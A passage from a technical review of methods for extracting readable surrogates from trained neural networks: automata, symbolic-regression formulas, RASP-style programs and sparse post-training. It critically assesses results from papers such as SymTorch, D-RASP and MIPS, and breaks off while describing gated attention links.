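An automaton can match a network's outputs even if the network has no corresponding internal states. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, looked for such states in a recurrent network as it learned parity. They trained it on every string of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. They treated two strings as one state only when both led to the same hidden state.

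At first the automaton had few states and gave random answers. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each of the 2,047 training strings, which amounts to memorizing them. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge until every transition led back to an existing state. At that point the network became accurate on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

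Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging with a simplified mathematical model. When two strings should give the same answer whatever follows them, moving their hidden states together can be the quickest way to reduce the error. The model predicts that only such pairs merge, and all 103,460 pairs that merged in the network matched this prediction. It also predicts that merging requires enough training data and small enough initial weights. Without them, the network fits its training strings but never forms a finite automaton.

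Some pairs of states that could have merged never did, so the finished network had many more than two states. Removing the redundant ones gave exactly the two-state parity machine. L* would miss these redundant states because it always produces the smallest automaton that fits. Its automaton can therefore describe what the network computes without showing how many states the network uses.

In a transformer trained on subtraction with remainders, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging in the hidden activations, although the attention patterns did merge. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested transformers for internal states using data for which the correct answer is known. The training data came from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produce a visible symbol at each step. Each Markov model had four hidden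 states and six symbols. X varied how clearly the symbols revealed the hidden state but kept the transition probabilities the same.

X trained small transformers to predict the next symbol, sorted their activations into four groups with k-means, and matched each group to a hidden state. It then counted how often the activations moved from one group to another and measured the KL divergence between these frequencies and the true transition probabilities. For comparison, it did the same with an untrained transformer and with randomly assigned states.

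| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

When the symbols revealed the state clearly, the extracted transitions were far better than random, but an untrained transformer gave almost the same result. Most of the structure therefore came from the input and the network's design rather than from training. Training made a clear difference only in the middle case. Anyone who groups activations into states should therefore run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network.

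X also replaced an activation with the center of a group and compared the transformer's output with the true symbol probabilities for the matching hidden state. In the clear case, the KL divergence fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the correct center and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one. In the middle case, only the correct center lowered the divergence. These results are stronger evidence than the transition frequencies because they show that the groups affect the transformer's output. When the symbols barely revealed the state, the correct and wrong centers had almost the same effect (0.0223 and 0.0228).

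All of these transformers predicted symbols almost as well as possible, including those with no usable groups, so accurate prediction is no evidence of discrete internal states. The tests were also easier than real extraction, because X gave k-means the correct number of states and used the true states to label the groups.

### Large alphabets, many states and irregular behavior

The running time of L* grows polynomially with the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. This is manageable for an alphabet of a few letters but not for a language model's vocabulary. With 50,000 symbols, a 100-state automaton has 5 million transitions. L* needs at least seven suffixes to tell 100 states apart by accept-or-reject answers, so filling its table would take about 35 million queries.

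If the inputs are numbers, the alphabet is effectively infinite. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, address this with lattice automata, whose transitions can cover whole intervals. One transition might apply to any number from 0 to 10, for example. Their method uses recorded runs of the network instead of queries:

1. Divide the possible inputs into a few classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers.
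2. Combine the recorded runs into a tree. Inputs of the same class follow the same branch, and the branch's interval widens to include each new number.
3. Record the range of hidden states that reach each point in the tree.
4. Merge points that give the same answer and have similar hidden states.

If two runs follow the same branches but end with different answers, the classes are too coarse, and the builder has to try finer ones.

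Slimi and colleagues tested the method on versions of the Tomita grammars in which non-negative and negative numbers replace the two symbols. They extracted automata with one to four states that matched all seven networks perfectly. But these languages depend only on whether each number is negative, so dividing the inputs at zero recovers the original two-symbol grammars. The results don't show how well the method would work if the builder didn't know where to divide the inputs.

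The number of states can also grow quickly when a network keeps track of several things at once. An automaton that tracks whether each of ten symbols has appeared an odd or even number of times needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, although a person could describe the rule in one sentence. Errors in the network can also add states, because L* treats every answer as exact and may create states to account for a few irregular answers. For language models, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapt L* in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* to compare next-symbol probabilities and ignore differences within a set tolerance. The builder has to choose the tolerance, much as earlier researchers had to choose the size of the cells.

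No finite automaton can completely reproduce behavior that isn't regular. Recognizing balanced parentheses, for example, requires counting how many are open, and a finite automaton can count only up to a fixed limit. In the experiments by Weiss and colleagues, each new counterexample raised the nesting depth the automaton could handle by one, and this could have continued for as long as the network counted correctly. The *Extended Version* describes a later method by Yellin and Weiss (2021) that uses this pattern. It compares the successive automata that L* proposes and infers from them a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe nesting of any depth.

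## Extracting formulas by symbolic regression

Automata suit networks that read symbols, but when a network's inputs and outputs are numbers, the surrogate can be a formula, such as m₁m₂/r² for the gravitational force between two bodies. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that closely matches a set of recorded outputs. Unlike an additive surrogate, a formula can multiply and divide features freely, and the builder doesn't have to choose its form in advance.

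### How the search works

PySR, Miles Cranmer's open-source program for symbolic regression, stores each formula as a tree in which operators join variables and constants. The tree for x₁x₂ + 3 has five nodes: a plus sign, a multiplication sign, x₁, x₂ and 3. By default, a formula's complexity is its number of nodes, but the user can make operators such as sine count for more. The user also chooses which operators the search may use.

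*SymTorch* describes the search as follows:

1. Start with several separate populations of formulas.
2. Draw a few formulas at random from one population and compare their error and complexity. The best one usually wins.
3. Copy the winner and alter the copy. A mutation changes, adds or removes a node, and a crossover swaps branches with another formula. Better copies are more likely to stay in the population.
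4. After many such contests, simplify the formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x) and tune their constants.
5. Occasionally move formulas between populations, then continue.

Throughout the search, PySR updates a list of the best formula found at each complexity. To recommend one, it gives each formula *j* a score based on how much it improves on the next simpler formula in the list:

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\ln(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

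Suppose PySR finds three formulas, with losses of 0.10 at complexity 5, 0.01 at complexity 7 and 0.009 at complexity 12. The second formula scores ln(10)/2, or about 1.15. The third scores about 0.02, because its five extra nodes reduce the remaining loss by only a tenth. PySR therefore recommends the second formula.

### Fitting each part of a network separately

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables and operators. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues made larger problems manageable in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) by fitting a separate formula to each part of a trained network. Suppose the true relationship is f(g(x₁) + … + g(x₁₀₀)), and finding either f or g means trying a billion formulas. Searching for both at once means trying every pair, or 10¹⁸ in total. If one part of a network learns f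 and another learns g, researchers can record each part's inputs and outputs and search for the two formulas separately, which takes two billion trials.

The researchers used graph networks. For each pair of particles, a message function takes the properties of both and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second part uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the forces on a particle add up to a net force that determines its acceleration.

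Cranmer and colleagues argue that the messages should represent forces under two conditions, since the resemblance alone doesn't guarantee that they do. First, the network must predict accelerations perfectly for any number of particles. Its second part must then give the same result whether it processes the total message or processes each message separately and adds the results, so it must be linear in the messages. Second, a message must have as many components as the force, which has two in a two-dimensional world. The linear relationship is then invertible, so each message must be a linear mixture of the force components. With 100 components, the relationship isn't invertible, and the network can spread the force across them in many ways.

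They tested this on simulations with four kinds of force (spring, electric, proportional to 1/r, and proportional to 1/r²), each in two and three dimensions.

| Messages | Prediction error, 2D springs | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 components | 0.047 | 0 of 8 |
| One component per dimension | 0.046 | 8 of 8 |
| 100 components with an L1 penalty | 0.045 | 6 of 8 |
| 100 components with a KL penalty | 1.7 | 4 of 8 |

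The first two networks predicted the springs almost equally well, but only the second network's messages yielded the law. Good predictions therefore don't show that a network contains a part with a simple formula.

For 2D springs, one extracted formula was approximately (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along each axis. It correctly gives zero force at r = 1, the spring's resting length. The weights 0.60 and 1.36 show how this network happened to mix the two force components.

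Their results also show why a builder should read PySR's whole list. For the 1/r² force in two dimensions, each component of the force is proportional to Δx/r³ or Δy/r³. The formula −142m₂Δy/r³ has the best selection score, 0.44, but leaves out Δx. The formula (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ reduces the error from 160 to 18 but scores 0.42. Its score is lower because the improvement came in several smaller steps.

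As a control, the researchers gave the raw data for every particle to Eureqa, a similar program they used for most of the study. It found only meaningless formulas that fitted poorly.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem without a known answer. They trained a graph network on a simulated universe to predict how much denser than average the matter is around a halo, a clump of dark matter, using the properties of nearby halos. With the L1 penalty, 99 of the 100 message components barely varied, so they needed a formula for only one. Combining it with the formula for the second part of the network gave

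$$\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, d_{ij})^{C_7}}.$$

Here δ is the excess density, *M* is a halo's mass, *d* is the distance between two halos, and the *C*s are constants. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so halos beyond a certain distance contribute almost nothing. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula.

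To test the formula on unfamiliar data, they trained a new network without the densest fifth of the halos. The search found a formula of the same form.

| Average error | Halos like those in training | Denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on halos like those in the training data but much more accurate on denser ones. It therefore generalized better than the network but did not match it closely, since their predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average on the denser halos. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers refitted the formula's constants to the true values in the last step. Refitting them to the network's outputs would be better for explaining the network.

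### When the network has no separate part for the law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues looked for a force law in a transformer, which has no part reserved for the forces between pairs of bodies. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. They then fine-tuned it to output the size of the gravitational force and ran PySR on those outputs.

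They repeated the search on five random samples of 1,000 points and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. Two of them were F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a control, they ran the same search on a simple model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and averaged the two most similar training cases. This gave Newton's law all five times, so the search was capable of finding it.

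All five of Vafa and colleagues' samples came from the same test set and the same trained transformer, which computes a single function. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but a simpler explanation is that no formula within PySR's size limit fits that function well, so the search returned a different poor fit each time. If m₁ is the planet's mass, which is at most about a thousandth of the Sun's, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is practically a constant. The researchers don't report how closely any of the five formulas matched the transformer's outputs. A builder should report this and repeat the search on several samples to see whether the formula changes.

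A test that doesn't depend on finding a formula provides better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the transformer on 100 small data sets in which the correct output was a simple function of the planets' true state (their masses, relative positions and velocities). A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have given similar outputs for similar states. The transformer often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

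The contrast with the graph networks comes from more than architecture. Cranmer and colleagues gave their networks the masses and trained them to predict accelerations, while the transformer received only positions and had to infer everything else. The reason for the transformer's failure was still unclear when *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigated it.

### Replacing a component with its formula

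*SymTorch* introduces a software package that records a network component's inputs and outputs, runs PySR on them, and replaces the component with the chosen formula. The rest of the network can then continue training with the formula in place.

The researchers repeated the graph network experiments and recovered the correct form of all four force laws they tried. But for the 1/r and 1/r² forces, the formulas left out the mass of the particle receiving the message. The message function had apparently learned the acceleration each neighbor causes, so the second part of the network did not need to divide by mass. Both arrangements give the same predictions, so only a formula for the message function shows which one the network uses.

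The researchers also studied the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic, meaning that small differences in starting values grow quickly. They converted its three variables into ten measurements and trained a network to predict how fast the measurements change. Within this network, a linear layer compressed the ten measurements to three numbers, a smaller network predicted how those numbers change, and another linear layer converted the predictions back to rates of change for the ten measurements. They replaced the smaller network with three formulas built only from addition, subtraction and multiplication.

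On later data from the trajectory used in training, the network had a mean squared error of 8.2 and the formulas had one of 15.7. Retraining the linear layers around the formulas lowered the formulas' error to 12.7. But on 200 trajectories with new starting points, the formulas were substantially more accurate than the network, both before and after this retraining.

The search used no division, sines or exponentials, which probably helped it find formulas similar to the true equations. Those equations multiply at most two variables together, and a linear change of coordinates doesn't alter that. The extracted formulas still contain small terms that multiply three variables, which must be errors.

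Knowing the true solution can also influence which complexity the builder chooses. A builder studying an unknown system can't rely on this knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers extracted formulas from networks trained on ten data points and the equations governing heat flow, a wave and a damped oscillator. They reported the formula at complexity 13 for each. The heat formula, sin(3.144x)e^(−1.981t), is very close to the true solution, and its complexity is exactly 13 because the researchers counted the sine and the exponential as 3 each. The oscillator formula leaves out a small phase shift that is in the true solution. Including it would raise the complexity to at least 15.

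### Reducing the number of inputs

Most components of large networks have far too many inputs for symbolic regression. One solution is to write the formula in terms of a few quantities that experts already use. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) does this for a network that predicts whether a jet of particles came from a quark or a gluon. The network receives data on up to 100 particles and summarizes them in 64 numbers.

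Vent and colleagues first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. A classifier using only five directions matched the full network's AUC of 0.902, and one using three exceeded 0.89. The first three directions correlate with the number and variety of particles, how the jet's energy spreads around its axis, and how evenly the particles share its momentum. They then used symbolic regression to approximate the network's output with compact formulas in physical quantities like these, first with one quantity and then with two.

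A physicist can read such a formula, but it is weak evidence of how the network reaches its answer. The network may compute something else that usually varies with the number of particles. To find out, a researcher would have to change the two quantities separately.

*SymTorch* also uses PCA, but writes its formulas directly in terms of the directions PCA finds. The researchers worked with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and replaced some of its MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately. They compressed each layer's 1,536 inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8, then fitted one formula to each of the 8 outputs. They replaced the least important layers first and measured how much perplexity rose from the original model's 10.79. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns more probability to the actual text.

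| Layers changed | Rise with formulas | Rise with compression only | Rise with layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

The "compression only" column gives results for the original layers with their inputs and outputs compressed in the same way. The paper attributes nearly all the loss to compression, which fits the results for up to three layers. Beyond three layers, the formulas do much better than the original layers with the same compression, and the paper doesn't explain why. Among the individual layers, the model's second layer is also an exception. Compression alone raised perplexity there by 4.8, but the formulas raised it by 1,982, so the formulas themselves failed.

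Skipping the least important layer raised perplexity by only 0.565, so its formulas recovered about a fifth of what the layer contributes. A constant equal to the layer's average output might have done as well, but the researchers didn't test one. The formulas are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what their 32 variables represent.

The method is only modestly useful for speeding up the model. Replacing one layer made it 2.4% faster. In the researchers' comparison, Llama-3.2-1B is faster than the versions with five, six or seven replaced layers, and its perplexity is equal or lower. This contradicts their claim that versions with up to seven replaced layers are among the best available trade-offs between speed and perplexity.

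### Formulas for one neighborhood

SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, is a version of LIME that fits a formula instead of a weighted sum near the chosen input. It also adds the nearest real examples to the artificial ones that LIME generates.

*SymTorch* compares SLIME with LIME at five inputs from each of eight data sets and describes SLIME as consistently more faithful to the network. On California house prices, SLIME's weighted squared error ranged from 0.2 to 0.7, and LIME's from 9 to 24. But the researchers ran LIME with its default settings, which fit a wide region, and then scored both methods on the narrower neighborhood used to fit SLIME. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of region. Fitting a linear model to SLIME's samples would show how much the formulas improve the fit.

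SLIME wasn't always better than LIME. At one input from a data set on incomes, the KL divergence between SLIME's prediction and the network's was 0.68, while LIME's was 0.00. At three of the five house price inputs, SLIME's formula fitted the neighborhood worse than a constant would have.

### Formulas outside their sample

The *SymTorch* researchers also asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and fitted a formula to its answers. The correct formula, x₀ + x₁, was on PySR's list, but the selection score favored a longer one. Without its smallest terms, it is approximately

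$$x_0 + x_1\left(1.07 + \frac{1}{x_0 - 70.16}\right).$$

The researchers interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. Within the sample, the fraction is small, falling from 0.034 at x₀ = 100 to 0.001 at x₀ = 999. But the formula has a pole at x₀ = 70.16, where the denominator is zero. It gives about −2,500 for 70 + 500 and about 1,200 for 71 + 500. The researchers didn't test two-digit numbers, but a model that adds 100 and 500 roughly correctly is unlikely to give answers like these.

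Similar problems occur inside the sample. One of the omitted terms contains 1/(sin(x₁) + 0.80), which jumps to around 100 when x₁ is 136, because the sine of 136 is about −0.79. A small constant multiplies this term, so the effect on the answer may be slight, but nothing about addition explains a jump at 136.

Before using a formula on new inputs, a builder should find the inputs that make any denominator zero and query the network near them. If the network's outputs don't jump there, the formula has a pole that the network lacks. Leaving division out of the search prevents poles, but it also makes laws such as 1/r² impossible to find exactly.

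## Translating trained transformers into programs

A formula takes a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer can process sequences of many lengths. For a transformer that has learned to sort numbers or copy lists, the most useful surrogate would be a short program that does the same task at every length.

Transformer researchers more often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that suffices for one behavior. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) that circuits are usually specific to one input length and one template. In a network that copies lists, for example, the next item could come from anywhere in the list, so a circuit needs a separate connection from every position to the output. A program needs only one instruction to find the current item in the original list and output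 the item after it.

### A language that mirrors a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts with the input symbols, called tokens, and their positions, called indices. It has three main kinds of operation:

- Select compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. This corresponds to an attention pattern.
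- Aggregate averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does.
- Elementwise operations change the values at each position separately, as MLP layers do.

Two lines are enough to reverse a string:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Given "hey", the first position selects the last, the middle selects itself, and the last selects the first, so the output is "yeh". The same lines reverse a string of any length. RASP has no loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

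According to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), short RASP programs define functions that transformers can easily represent. The paper therefore conjectures that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task.

However, the existence of a program doesn't show that a trained network runs it. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. As *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes, the similarity varied, and the patterns for reversing a string matched only partially. Researchers have to start from a network's weights to find out which program it runs.

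### An exact translation

Huang and colleagues translate a transformer's weights into D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a version of RASP. Its select operation scores each pair of positions instead of marking it true or false, and aggregate turns the scores into attention weights with softmax, as a transformer does. Another operation, project, converts the results into logits for the possible next tokens.

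The method applies to transformers with the same design as GPT-2. Such a network first represents each position as the sum of a vector for its token and a vector for its place in the sequence. Let *t* and *p* be lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token or position, and let *E* and *P* be the matrices that turn them into vectors. An attention head in the first layer, with weight matrices *Q* and *K*, scores how strongly position *i* attends to position *j*:

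$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E t_j + P p_j).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes a select operation. One term, $t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j$, depends only on the two tokens. The matrix in parentheses has a row and a column for every token, so a reader can look up how strongly a 7 attends to a 3. The other terms compare tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. The head then averages the tokens and the positions separately, which creates two new variables for later layers to use.

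The obstacle is layer normalization, which rescales the vector *x* at each position before the next component uses it. Huang and colleagues replace it with a linear version:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \varepsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\rightarrow\quad (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta.$$

Standard layer normalization divides by the spread of the whole vector, which changes with the input, so the result doesn't split into separate terms. The linear version multiplies by a constant instead. If this replacement leaves the network's outputs unchanged, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network. In practice, the replacement is approximate. Huang and colleagues cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to use the linear version with little loss of performance. But a program extracted after fine-tuning would describe the altered network,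 not the original.

The exact program is far too long to read because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. The program starts with two variables. In a network with four heads per layer, each head adds its own version of every variable, multiplying the number of variables by five. Sending each of these through the MLP layer separately then doubles the number. The total grows tenfold with each layer, reaching 20,000 after four layers. Every head also compares every variable with every other, so the number of select operations grows with the square of the number of variables. A one-layer network becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616 lines. By the same calculation, GPT2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than 10³² lines.

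### Pruning the program

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by giving each connection *e* a gate, which holds the probability θ of keeping it. They train the gates to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{pruned}) + \lambda \sum_e \theta_e.$$

The first term penalizes changes to the network's predictions and the second penalizes connections. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the signal that the connection carried. The researchers repeat the process with different values of λ to find programs of different lengths. They also fit the constants for the linear layer normalization during this step.

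The method prunes in stages, without writing out the full program. It first prunes connections between whole components, each of which stands for many paths, then individual paths, and finally individual select operations. Where possible, it also replaces an MLP layer that has several inputs with a sum of newly fitted MLPs that have one input each.

Next, the researchers try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with named operations called primitives. For example, "k==q" attends to matching values, "k==q−1" attends to the previous position, and "harden" keeps only the largest value in a list. The researchers test each primitive in the program and keep it if the predictions still match well enough. They replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLPs. The rest remain as matrices or small neural networks, which a person has to interpret from plots and sample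 inputs.

Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs up to 150 symbols long. A match requires the same prediction at every scored position. If the task is to copy a list of 50 numbers, a single differing number makes the input a mismatch. To reach 90% on such lists, the program must agree with the network about 99.8% of the time at each position, assuming errors are independent.

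This is a demanding test of fidelity, but it is weak evidence that the program works the way the network does. Most of the translated networks are almost always correct, so a program could match their outputs by solving the task differently. It is better evidence that the program comes from the network's own weights and still works after the researchers ablated everything else. However, they fitted the gates, constants and split MLPs to preserve the network's outputs, so the result shows that the remaining parts are sufficient, but the network may also use parts that the program leaves out.

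Some final programs also fall below the 90% threshold. Replacing matrices with primitives lowered one counting program's match from 94% to 86%. A program that solves three interleaved majority problems fell from 92% to 80%.

### Two extracted programs

One task is to find the most frequent letter in a string. The one-layer and four-layer networks described above both reduce to essentially the same three lines:

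```
a1 = aggregate(v=token)
logits1 = project(a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no select operation, so it gives every position equal weight, and a1 holds the share of each letter in the input. The second line uses each letter's share as its score, ignoring the markers at the start and end of the input. The third line turns the scores into probabilities, and the most frequent letter gets the highest.

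The program for copying a list without repeated items has seven lines. Suppose the list is 7, 3, 9 and the network has just written 7.

1. Select the position immediately before each position.
2. Store the token from that position in a1. At the original 3, a1 now holds 7.
3. Select the position where a1 equals the current token. The current token is 7, so this selects the original 3.
4. Copy the token at that position, 3, into a2.
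5. Use a2 to raise the logit for 3.
6. Add a small, constant preference for the marker that ends the output.
7. Convert the logits into probabilities.

The network writes 3, then repeats the process to find 9. After 9, nothing is left to copy, so the preference in line 6 ends the output. A special case in line 3 finds the first item at the start. Researchers had already proposed that transformers copy with this method, known as an induction head, and the pipeline recovered it automatically.

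The paper reports a 94% match between this program and the network. This is puzzling because the program is 100% accurate and the network is more than 99% accurate at every length tested, so they should agree on at least 98% of lists.

The extracted programs can also reveal differences that the outputs don't. Huang and colleagues translated a network at two points in training, and it was almost perfectly accurate at both. The network copies lists in which individual items can repeat but pairs of neighboring items can't. The earlier version matches the current item and the one before it separately, then adds the results. The later version uses an MLP layer to combine three neighboring items into one representation.

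### Which networks could be translated

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and 17 formal languages, for which the network had to predict every symbol that could come next.

| | Tasks where a network handled longer inputs | Of these, translated | Tasks where none did | Of these, translated |
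|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three unsuccessful algorithmic tasks were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. Some of the successful programs were very simple. For example, the program for strings made only of 1s gives the same prediction at every position without reading the input.

The networks that handle longer inputs are usually the ones that can be translated, with some exceptions. The researchers also trained ten networks with different random starting weights for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. For the interleaved majority problems, they translated two networks even though none of the ten handled the longest inputs. For lists in which no pair repeats, all ten networks handled the longest inputs, but only seven could be translated.

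Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks they could not translate rely on entangled mechanisms that don't resemble a program. They offer two pieces of evidence. First, when they restored the original layer normalization and pruned those networks again, most still needed a large share of their connections. Second, they took six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but failed on longer ones, and tried to match them only on the shorter inputs. Three could then be translated. For the other three, linear layer normalization still reduced the match to almost zero, so irregular behavior on long inputs does not fully explain why they were hard to translate.

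The failures may still reflect a limit of the method. The unsuccessful networks in the table all failed at the same step, because their predictions no longer matched the originals once layer normalization was made linear. A network can depend on layer normalization and still use a simple algorithm. For strings of correctly nested parentheses with a maximum depth, the researchers translated the networks for depths of 2, 4 and 12, but not the one for a depth of 3, although it was perfectly accurate at every length tested. The program for depth 4 has only four lines, and changing its limit from 4 to 3 would solve the depth-3 task. The depth-3 network may use a different algorithm, but the failed translation is not evidence that it does.

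Another translation may have failed because of limits in the language itself. The network had learned to recognize strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0, and it made no mistakes on inputs of up to 150 symbols. Theory predicts that C-RASP, a close relative of D-RASP, can't express this rule for strings of every length. The network could be using operations that these languages lack, or a shortcut that would fail beyond 150 symbols.

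A failed translation shows that the method found no short program, but it doesn't show why. Someone building a surrogate should check whether making layer normalization linear changes the network's predictions by itself before concluding that the network's mechanism is entangled.

### From recurrent networks to Python

An earlier method, MIPS, converts recurrent networks into Python code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe it as follows:

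1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that performs the task with perfect test accuracy.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that computes the same function, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states and look for clusters that represent bits or whole numbers.
4. Make lookup tables that give the next state and the output for each combination of values.
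5. Use symbolic regression to find short formulas that reproduce the tables, then insert them into a Python template.

In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. For whole numbers, MIPS looks for values on an evenly spaced grid. Hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can represent 1, 2, 4 and 5. The lookup tables describe a finite automaton, but the formulas can be much shorter than a diagram of every state.

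Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of 10 or 20 integers, and it produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. The researchers included only tasks that their recurrent networks learned perfectly, so the 30 failures of MIPS occurred in extracting a program from the trained network.

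MIPS also benefits from choosing the smallest network that works, which isn't possible for someone who has to explain an existing one. Its search for bits quickly becomes impractical because it tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 20 trillion for four.

Ordinary transformers are even harder to translate into programs because their features overlap. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a transformer designed to be read as code. This transformer performs about as well as MIPS on the tasks they share.

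### The distance to large language models

Neither MIPS nor D-RASP comes close to translating a large language model. Huang and colleagues' networks have at most four layers, and each learned a single task with a vocabulary of about 150 symbols or fewer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single matrix comparing every pair of tokens would have 2.5 billion entries. Most current language models also encode positions differently from GPT-2, so the translation would need changes to apply to them.

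Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because the training data is so varied. Weiss and colleagues likewise didn't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP. A more realistic aim is to extract a short program for one task that a language model performs. Other researchers have found induction heads in language models, which work much like the copying program above. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their method can extract such programs from a language model.

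## Making a trained model sparse by further training

Researchers can make a trained language model easier to read by training it further, penalizing every connection it uses while requiring its predictions to stay about as accurate as before. If this works, the model stops using most of its connections and a person can trace the rest. The model is still a transformer, and no one can yet translate a whole language model into a short program.

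Researchers had already used further training to remove layer normalization. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) removed it from the smallest GPT-2 by training on another 500 million tokens. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended this to every size of GPT-2.

The alternative is to train a sparse model from scratch, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They held most weights at zero during training and obtained circuits that people could follow, but they struggled to scale these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. Starting from a trained model avoids learning everything again.

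### Why cutting connections afterward is not enough

The simplest way to make a trained network sparse is to delete its least important weights, then train it briefly to recover its accuracy. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on transformers that classify images. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class. These circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 15.6% to 15.9% in versions with 70% or 90% of their weights removed. The pruned circuits contained about three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Zhang suggests that pruning leaves the computation organized as it was during dense training, whereas training with a sparsity constraint can reorganize it.

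Deleting attention links, through which one position in a text reads from another, has similar problems. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that keeping only the *k* highest-scoring links at each position after training immediately breaks the model's performance. A small *k* removes links the model needs, and a large one leaves too many to interpret. Every position also gets the same number of links, even where the attention head has nothing useful to read. According to *UNIQUE* (2026), methods that skip links without retraining, usually to save computing time, often remove relatively few to avoid degrading the model.

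### A gate on every attention link

Draye and colleagues instead give each link a gate that is either open or closed. They took this design from *SPARTAN* (2024), which introduced it for models that predict how objects affect one another. When position *i* reads from position *j*, the gate is a random draw:

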